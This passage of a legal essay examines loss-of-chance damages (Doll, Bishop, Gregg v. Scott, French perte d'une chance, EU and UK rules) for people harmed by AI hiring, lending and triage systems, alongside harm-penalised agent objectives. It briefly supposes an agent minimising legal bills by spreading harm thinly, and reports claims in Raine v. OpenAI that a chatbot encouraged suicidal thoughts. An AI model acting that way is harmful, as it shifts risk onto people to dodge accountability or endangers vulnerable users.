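In *Doll v. Brown* (1996), the Seventh Circuit suggested dividing the loss. Charles Doll was an electrician at a government hospital who had lost his larynx to throat cancer. His superiors refused to consider him for promotion to foreman and appointed Dennis Stein, who had been chosen over him for a more junior post two years earlier. If a court had to decide whether Doll would have got the job, he would probably lose. Judge Richard Posner thought it fairer to ask how much of a chance the hospital had taken from him. The court did not decide whether the law allowed this, because neither side had argued the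 point, but it recommended the idea to other judges.

Posner imagined an employer that discriminates against four equally qualified applicants and hires a fifth. He would award each of the four 25% of the lost pay. That share is right only if the fifth applicant would have had no chance in a fair competition. If all five were equally qualified, each would have had a 20% chance, and the four awards would add up to 80% of the lost pay.

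The same court approved such a division in *Bishop v. Gainer* (2001), a case about race discrimination in the Illinois State Police. Two officers had competed for the same promotion. The trial judge put their chances at 45% and 30%, left 25% for another candidate, and awarded back pay in those proportions. Both officers wanted full back pay, which would have made the police pay twice for one job. The appeals court admitted that the percentages involved "more art than science" but saw no fairer method.

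The percentages must account for everyone who might have won, including people who never sue. In *Alexander v. City of Milwaukee* (2007), 17 white police lieutenants proved discrimination over a period in which the city made 41 promotions to captain. The trial judge told jurors to compare each lieutenant only with the other claimants. The Seventh Circuit ordered a new calculation that included all eligible candidates. If 17 claimants had 17 equally good colleagues who did not sue, leaving those colleagues out would double every claimant's calculated chance. Juries can overestimate chances in other ways too. In *Biondo v. City of Chicago* (2004), the Seventh Circuit found it odd that juries had treated most of the claimants as certain to win promotion when nearly all of them had failed to advance in later competitions.

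The *Alexander* decision also requires awards for emotional distress to shrink with the chance of promotion. This seems less sound, because an officer passed over because of his race suffers the whole insult, whatever his chance of promotion was.

In *Baylie*, the Seventh Circuit applied the method to a larger group. Suppose 150 black workers apply for promotion and a fair process would promote 15 of them, but the employer promotes only 10. Five of the 140 workers who were not promoted have lost a promotion, and nobody knows which five. Each of the 140 could receive 5/140 of the extra pay that comes with a promotion, though the court thought this remedy suited a class action better than a claim by one or two workers.

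### When one person's loss is another's gain

Suppose a screening tool wrongly drops 20 of 50 equally good applicants for one post. Each of the 50 should have had a 2% chance. The 20 lose that chance, so their losses add up to 0.4 of a job. The other 30 now have a 3.3% chance each, and their gains also add up to 0.4 of a job. If the job is worth the same to everyone, total expected welfare has not changed.

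An agent that maximised total welfare would have no reason to fix the tool, because the error's expected benefit and expected harm are both 0.4 and cancel in the utility. An agent using the harm-penalised objective of Richens and colleagues would also subtract λ × 0.4, so it would avoid the error at any positive level of harm aversion, λ.

The loss of 0.4 of a job means there is a 40% probability that one of the 20 applicants would have got the post. If the tool repeats the mistake for 1,000 vacancies, it drops 20,000 applicants, and about 400 of them lose a job they would have got. No applicant could prove under the preponderance standard that they were one of the 400, but paying all 20,000 applicants 2% of the value of a job each would cover the total loss. The subtraction and ratio methods give the same result here because the dropped applicants have no chance left.

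The employment cases support counting losses separately from gains. The Illinois State Police promoted somebody and presumably paid him a captain's or sergeant's wage, but the court did not deduct his gain from the losing officers' awards. It objected only to compensating two people in full for one lost promotion. These claims arose under discrimination statutes and the Constitution, though the court took its method for dividing the loss from tort law.

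The timing of the measurement also matters. If a random fault dropped the 20 applicants, then before it struck, each of the 50 had a 60% chance of staying in and a 1-in-30 chance of the job if they did. Their overall chance was 2%, the same as without the fault, so there was no interventionist harm until the tool had selected the 20. If the tool instead drops everyone with a gap in their career, those applicants have lost their chance from the start.

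### A slower car and a scary gas

Richens and colleagues measure the harm to a group by adding up the expected harm to its members. Beckers and colleagues argue that such totals can conflict with what most people think.

In one of their examples, a manufacturer must choose how fast its driverless cars travel. At the speed limit, one trip in a million ends in a fatal crash. At 80% of the limit, the risk is half that. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower one 0.9 and a fatal one −1,000,000. With a quick trip as the default, the expected harm per trip is about 0.5 at the speed limit and 0.1 at the lower speed, so minimising expected harm favours the slower car. Most people in the example prefer the faster one, even after hearing the figures.

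Beckers and colleagues explain this preference with probability weighting, an idea from decision theory. They multiply each harm by w(p), the weight people give to a probability p, instead of by p itself. If people treat a risk of one in two million as zero, the faster car's weighted harm is zero, while the slower car's is still 0.1 because it wastes time.

The preference has a simpler explanation, however. With the stated probabilities, the slower car is better only if a death is more than 200,000 times as bad as losing the full value of a quick trip. Beckers and colleagues gave death a utility of −1,000,000. If people put it at −150,000, they would prefer the faster car without misjudging any risk. We therefore cannot tell from the example whether people ignore small probabilities or just value their time more than Beckers and colleagues assumed.

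Another puzzle comes from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who compares three events:

- **A:** one person dies prematurely.
- **B:** five million people have moderate headaches.
- **C:** five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of death.

He suggests that most people think A is worse than B, however many headaches there are. They also think C is worse than A when a poisonous gas threatens a city, and B is worse than C when people with headaches could drive out to buy medicine and the drive carries the one-in-a-million risk. Together, these judgements form a cycle in which A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A.

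Beckers and colleagues answer that there is no real cycle, because C stands for two different situations. They argue that people ignore the familiar risk of driving and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas. This may well describe how people think, but about five people would die in either version. Consent is a better reason to treat the two differently, since each driver accepts a risk for his own relief, while nobody in the city agreed to breathe the gas. Consent often matters in tort law too, and it can justify different answers without changing any probability.

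Tort law gives less support to the view that no number of headaches could be worse than a death, because courts award money for both. If a careless company owed $100 for each of five million headaches, it would owe $500 million, far more than courts usually award for a death. Davis notes that class actions let people bring claims that are too small to pursue alone. But the amount owed does not settle which event is morally worse, and someone could reasonably save the one life first.

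### Whether to weight probabilities as people do

Courts that award damages for lost chances usually use the probabilities without weighting them. Posner argued in *Doll* that if a plaintiff who loses a 25% chance gets 25% of full damages, one who loses a 75% chance should get 75%. Stern and Kadane also leave the probabilities unweighted, and they account for people's dislike of risk in the value they assign to each outcome.

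Posner suggested that courts ignore very small chances, which resembles the weighting in the car example, but his reason was to keep speculative claims from overwhelming the courts. Ignoring small chances makes sense for a single claim, because a trial can cost more than the loss, but it could be disastrous for a fleet of cars. Over a billion trips, the faster car would kill about 1,000 people and the slower one about 500. A manufacturer that rounded each risk down to zero would leave about 500 avoidable deaths out of its decision.

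The preponderance standard can be thought of as a crude probability weighting that turns 19% into zero and 60% into 100%. Rivlin's objection to using it for repeated wrongs applies equally to the weights that psychologists have measured. If w(p) differs from p, the weighted total for many similar decisions will differ from the number of people harmed, and the gap will grow with more decisions.

It is also unclear which weights an AI agent should copy. Beckers and colleagues quote the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who wrote that people either neglect highly unlikely events or overweight them. Overweighting can lead to deaths. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, presumably because they overestimated the risk of another attack. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that deaths rose significantly as a result.

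An agent that counts harm therefore makes an error if it weights probabilities as people do. Those weights can still help it predict how people will behave. If buyers reject a slow driverless car and keep driving themselves, the slower setting might lead to more deaths, and the manufacturer should include that in its estimate of the risks. Fear can also be a harm in its own right. An agent can count the distress of a city that has heard about the gas without raising its estimate of how many people will die.

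### Harm that falls on one group

Beckers and colleagues have a stronger objection to simple addition when harm falls mostly on one group. They compare two policies that each harm 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. Most of us would feel differently about a policy whose victims were all poor African-Americans than about one whose victims were effectively random.

Overweighting small probabilities, a method they take from Heidari and co-authors, does not capture this concern well. Suppose one policy is certain to harm a particular person, and another gives each of 1,000 people a one-in-a-thousand risk of the same harm. Each policy is expected to harm one person, but people tend to find the first more troubling. If we weight a one-in-a-thousand risk as three in a thousand, the second policy's weighted harm is three and the first's is still one, so the weighting makes the less troubling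 policy look worse.

In the other proposal from Beckers and colleagues, the designer lists groups that a policy must not harm disproportionately. The agent adds up everyone's harm as before, then adds a fixed penalty, α, if the average harm in any listed group exceeds the overall average by more than a margin, β.

Suppose two triage rules each kill 140 of 1,000 patients. Under the first, every patient's chance of survival falls by 14 percentage points. Under the second, it falls by 35 points for 400 patients from one district and doesn't change for anyone else. The district's average loss is 21 points above the overall average, so if β is 20 points, the second rule incurs the penalty. If the district's loss fell to 33 points and the other eight deaths happened elsewhere, the penalty would disappear, although the rule would be almost as unfair. Once one group has triggered the penalty, disproportionate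 harm to a second group doesn't increase it. A penalty that applied to each group and grew with the disparity would avoid both problems.

Compensation in tort law does not change with the pattern of harm in this way. Under the ratio method, the hospital pays 140 awards for 140 deaths, whether they are spread across the city or confined to one district. The all-or-nothing rule can reward a defendant for spreading harm thinly, because the defendant pays nothing if no victim's probability of causation passes 50%. An agent trained only to minimise a company's legal bills might learn to spread harm thinly for this reason.

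Discrimination law is a better model for the group penalty, because it treats singling people out as a separate wrong. Courts can punish that wrong with punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victims' losses. In *Alexander*, the jury ordered the police chief and five commissioners each to pay $17,000 in punitive damages to every one of the 17 officers. The Seventh Circuit accepted that punitive damages were available but held that the amounts should reflect each defendant's own fault. It based compensation on what the officers had lost, which was only a chance of promotion.

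## Claiming in court for a chance lost to an AI decision

As of December 2026, people whose chances fell because of an AI system still have to rely mostly on law that judges developed for human mistakes. The result of a claim depends on the country and on what the chance was for. The table shows what claimants can usually get if they can prove carelessness or discrimination but not that it probably changed the outcome.

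| | Chance of surviving or recovering from illness | Chance of a job, a loan or winning a legal claim |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Partial damages in about half the states | Usually nothing, except in some discrimination cases |
| England | Nothing | Partial damages if the chance depended on a third party's decision |
| France | Partial damages | Partial damages |

### Patients in the United States

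Pressman relies on a 2015 survey that found 24 states had accepted some version of the loss-of-chance doctrine, 17 had rejected it, four had put off a decision and five had never considered it. California, Texas and Florida, the three most populous states, are not among the 24.

Two of the undecided states ruled in 2020, and neither adopted the doctrine. In *Parkes v. Hermann*, a doctor failed to give a stroke patient a drug that offered a 40% chance of a better outcome. The Supreme Court of North Carolina rejected the patient's claim and left any change to the legislature. In *Estate of Frey v. Mastroianni*, the Supreme Court of Hawaii thought it "incongruous" to treat a lost chance as the injury. Juries there already ask whether negligence was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which does not require a probability above 50%. Pressman objects that the court gave no clear guidance on how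 much to award. A Hawaii jury could presumably give the family in the triage case anything from nothing to full damages.

Members of the American Law Institute approved the medical malpractice volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third* in 2024, according to the institute's project page. Section 8 of that volume covers lost chance. Members approved the companion volume on remedies in May 2026. These summaries of the law do not bind courts, but judges often follow them.

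The 2024 malpractice draft that Pressman quotes treats the lost chance as the injury, but it leaves open whether patients may sue before they know the outcome and whether a legal deadline could force them to. The timing could matter a lot with software. If an audit revealed that a triage system had sent a thousand patients to the wrong queue, the hospital might tell them all at once. Those still in treatment would have to decide whether to sue without knowing if they would recover, and those who waited might lose the right to sue.

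Even in a state that accepts the doctrine, how much the family recovers may depend on whom it sues. A claim against the hospital is for malpractice, so the family would get 14% of full damages by subtraction. A claim against the company that built the triage system would probably be for product liability, where courts have rarely applied the doctrine, so the family could recover nothing. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle & Co.*, the court did not apply it, and the woman whose contraceptive device had less than doubled her risk recovered nothing.

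### Whether only patients should recover

The court in *Matsuyama* gave several reasons for limiting the doctrine to medicine, including doctors' duties, better statistics, and the fact that many patients already have less than an even chance when they seek help. Pressman thinks none of these reasons justifies a fixed limit.

He argues that even if reliable figures existed in 99% of medical cases and only 1% of others, that would be no reason to reject claims in the 1%. He also thinks the point about patients' poor odds doesn't apply to people whose risk was low to begin with. If a company carelessly exposes people to a pesticide that raises their risk of cancer from 1% to 1.8%, the probability that the pesticide caused any particular case of cancer among them is about 44%. None of those who get cancer can prove their case, although they all started with a 99% chance of avoiding the disease.

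Pressman also answers Simons, who would refuse partial damages for ordinary accidents such as a fall on an over-waxed floor. Pressman replies that the fall seems a poor case for such damages only because nobody has figures for it. He adds that makers of drugs and chemicals, like doctors, may know in advance that claimants will fail.

However, Pressman concedes that an all-or-nothing rule can deter carelessness as well as partial damages do when defendants cannot predict which kind of case they will face. The rule deters too little when defendants can predict this, which makes his argument stronger for widely used software than for ordinary accidents. Suppose a lender's model carelessly lowers a group's chance of approval from 30% to 20%. The probability that the error caused a particular refusal is 10/80, or 12.5%, so no refused applicant can prove that it did. The lender could work this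 out from its own records before anyone sued, and the same records would supply the figures that a court needs.

The American Law Institute's drafters are more cautious. They accept that several of the arguments for compensating patients for a lost chance might also apply to lawyers' clients, though few courts have agreed. A lost-chance claim might therefore be more likely to succeed against a company offering AI legal services than against other software companies. The drafters warn that extending the doctrine beyond the professions would give it "potentially enormous scope".

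### Wrong scores that nobody sees

People who lose a chance of credit or work face another obstacle in American federal courts, which can hear a claim only if the claimant has suffered a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit bureau had compared people's first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez after seeing a report that called him a potential match. He sued for himself and 8,184 others with similar alerts on their files.

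The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. It compared the alerts on the other 6,332 to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer. A risk that never materialised was not enough for damages unless it had caused some separate harm. The majority gave the example of a woman who gets home safely after a reckless driver endangers her, which is much like Simons's driver who hits nobody. Someone at risk may still be able to get a court order to stop the danger.

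An applicant usually meets this requirement if an employer or lender has acted on a wrong score, and so does a family whose relative has died. But patients who recovered after a late scan probably could not claim in federal court for the lost chance alone. State courts, which hear most malpractice claims, do not have to follow this requirement.

A statute can also make it unnecessary to estimate the chance. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Ramirez relied on, a court can award each consumer $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation without working out how likely a lender was to approve the loan. But the award may be far from what the person lost.

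### One applicant and many rejections

The best-known American case on AI hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says that more than a hundred employers using Workday's software rejected him. In 2024 a federal judge in California let him sue Workday on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over who chose to join. They did not have to show at that stage that anyone would have hired them, because their shared complaint was that they had to compete on unequal terms. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated or what a lost chance of a job was worth.

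Suing the supplier instead of the employers could let a claimant combine his chances across many jobs. Suppose a biased tool rejects a man for 100 jobs, and with a fair tool he would have had a 2% chance of getting each one. His claim against each employer would fail, because he cannot prove that that employer would have hired him. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one would have hired him is 87%, so he could show under the preponderance standard that he lost a job because of the tool.

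In practice, the chances are not independent, because whatever makes one employer reject an applicant may lead others to do the same. The probability would therefore be lower than 87%, perhaps much lower. A court would also need evidence that the tool, and not the employers' own requirements, caused the rejections.

Claims over AI decisions can also settle before a court has to value the loss. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, housing applicants claimed that a tenant-scoring system discriminated against Black and Hispanic people who used housing vouchers. SafeRent agreed in 2024 to pay about $2.3 million, without admitting liability.

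### A chance that depends on someone else

English law compensates clients for a lost chance more readily than it compensates patients. In *Allied Maples v. Simmons & Simmons* (1995), a company bought some businesses and became liable for old leases, a risk its solicitors had failed to warn it about. The Court of Appeal required the company to prove on the balance of probabilities that, with proper advice, it would have tried to renegotiate. It then had to show only a real or substantial chance that the seller would have agreed, and its damages depended on the size of that chance.

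The woman whose AI agent missed the deadline for her insurance appeal could use the same two steps if the company behind the agent owed her a duty of care. She had asked for the appeal, so she could easily prove she wanted it. Its success depended on someone else's decision, so she could recover 40% of what winning would have been worth. A borrower could make a similar claim if a mortgage broker's software sent a lender the wrong income figures. The man with the cough had nearly the same chance as the woman, 39%, but his family would get nothing under *Gregg v. Scott*.

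English courts also discount strong chances. A client who loses a 70% chance of a favourable decision by a third party usually gets 70% of what that decision would have been worth. Pressman wants something close to this for every tort case.

### What the UK taskforce says about causation

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-supported group led by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues), deals only with harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, though Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

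The drafters see no general difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that if nobody knows why a system produced an output, the drafters expect experts to help by running it again under different conditions. Missing records might prevent this. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) describes an existing rule that lets a court judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically if the defendant's breach caused the gap in the evidence.

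If a developer should have kept a triage system's inputs but did not, it might therefore have trouble denying that a carefully developed version would have flagged the man's referral. His family would still have to prove that scanning him promptly would probably have saved him.

The drafters also discuss two exceptions to the but-for test. The first comes from *Fairchild v. Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), in which workers had breathed asbestos while working for several employers. No one could prove scientifically whose asbestos had caused their cancers, so the House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. The drafters suggest that a court might also adapt the test if an AI system's opacity made it impossible to establish what would have happened otherwise.

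The late scan certainly increased the man's risk of death, but the majority in *Gregg* refused to extend *Fairchild* to a missed diagnosis. That result is hard to reconcile with *Heneghan v. Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), in which a worker had died of lung cancer after asbestos exposure at several workplaces. The Court of Appeal made six employers, who together accounted for about 35% of his exposure, each pay damages in proportion to its share. English law can therefore award partial damages for lung cancer when it is uncertain which employer's asbestos caused it, but not when it is uncertain whether a late scan made it fatal.

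The final version added the second exception, material contribution to damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, it applies when several parties carelessly contributed to one harm and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient. For example, a hospital and a developer might make separate mistakes that together delay a scan. According to Mandagere, the claimant must still show that the harm would not have happened without the parties' combined conduct. The exception would not help a patient who would probably have died even if everyone had been careful.

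Mills & Reeve also reports the drafters' view that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an affordable AI system that is very good at finding tumours. Suppose such a system would have raised a patient's chance of survival from 25% to 39%. The radiologist may have breached the duty of care, but if the patient dies, the claim will still fail on causation.

### The French alternative

French law treats patients and clients alike. Its doctrine of *perte d'une chance* treats the certain disappearance of a favourable possibility as a loss in itself. French courts first used it in the nineteenth century for litigants harmed by legal officials' mistakes, and extended it to patients in the 1960s. They award a fraction of the full loss, based on the size of the lost chance.

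In 2013 the Cour de cassation, the highest French court for civil cases, held that any lost chance, even a small one, gives a right to compensation. In 2025 it held that judges who find a lost chance cannot refuse to compensate it just because the claimant asked for full damages. Claimants still have to prove whatever fault the law requires and show that the chance was real.

The doctrine could cover a patient, job applicant, borrower or client whose chances fell because of careless use of AI. It also reduces some large awards, since a patient who loses an 80% chance may receive only 80% of full damages. Baroness Hale worried about this reduction when she considered allowing lost-chance claims in England.

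### When European courts presume causation

The EU has no general rule on lost chances. Its AI Act regulates AI systems but does not address private claims for compensation, as the Society for Computers and Law's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* points out. The revised Product Liability Directive does address such claims, for products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares the directive and the UK statement as different approaches to regulation. The directive counts software as a product, whereas British strict liability probably does not cover pure software. Under the directive, an injured person must prove a defect but not carelessness.

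The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination on their own, so it will not help most people who lose a chance of a job, a loan or a legal claim. For those it does cover, it requires courts to make several presumptions:

- **Defect.** A court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
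- **Causation.** Once the claimant has established a defect, a court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. The third would probably not help the family in the triage case, because a 19% probability of causation is hard to call likely. It is more useful in countries such as Germany, where judges must normally be convinced of causation and a probability just above 50% is not enough. A claimant there with a 70% probability might fail under the ordinary rule but succeed with the presumption.

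The second presumption might help even below 50%. If the triage system was defective because it overlooked signs of lung cancer, a death from lung cancer is typically consistent with that defect. The manufacturer would then have to show that the man would have died anyway. The probability of that is 81% by the manufacturer's figures, but countries may differ on whether this is enough to rebut the presumption. German malpractice law has a similar presumption for gross treatment errors, and the doctor can generally defeat it only by showing that causation was extremely unlikely. If courts treated the directive's presumption that way, the family could get full damages.

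In that case, the manufacturer might have to pay for every death after a late scan, but it would pay for none if courts accepted its figures as a rebuttal. The presumption works well when claimants cannot find out how a system failed, but poorly when the survival rates are known and give a probability of 19%. National courts would still need a rule for partial damages, like the one France has.

The European Commission has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. In negligence claims, the directive would have let courts presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output or failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output, or the lack of it, caused the damage. The withdrawal therefore makes little difference to the triage family's main problem of proving that a prompt scan would have saved the patient.

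### The cases so far

No court appears to have put a value on a chance lost to an AI system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary of the taskforce's January draft mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The tribunal awarded him about C$650, the difference between the fares. It did not need to reduce the award for uncertainty about what someone else would have decided.

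*Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending California case, shows how hard such an estimate can be. As Mandagere reports, the claimants say that ChatGPT encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents. OpenAI says that ChatGPT referred him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. A court trying to estimate how much the conversations reduced his chance of survival would have no statistics comparable to the survival rates for each stage of a cancer.

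An insurance case, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, may offer better figures. Patients and their families claim that the insurer used an algorithm to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. In 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract continue. According to the complaint, over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so a patient who never appealed may have had a chance of getting care well below 90%.
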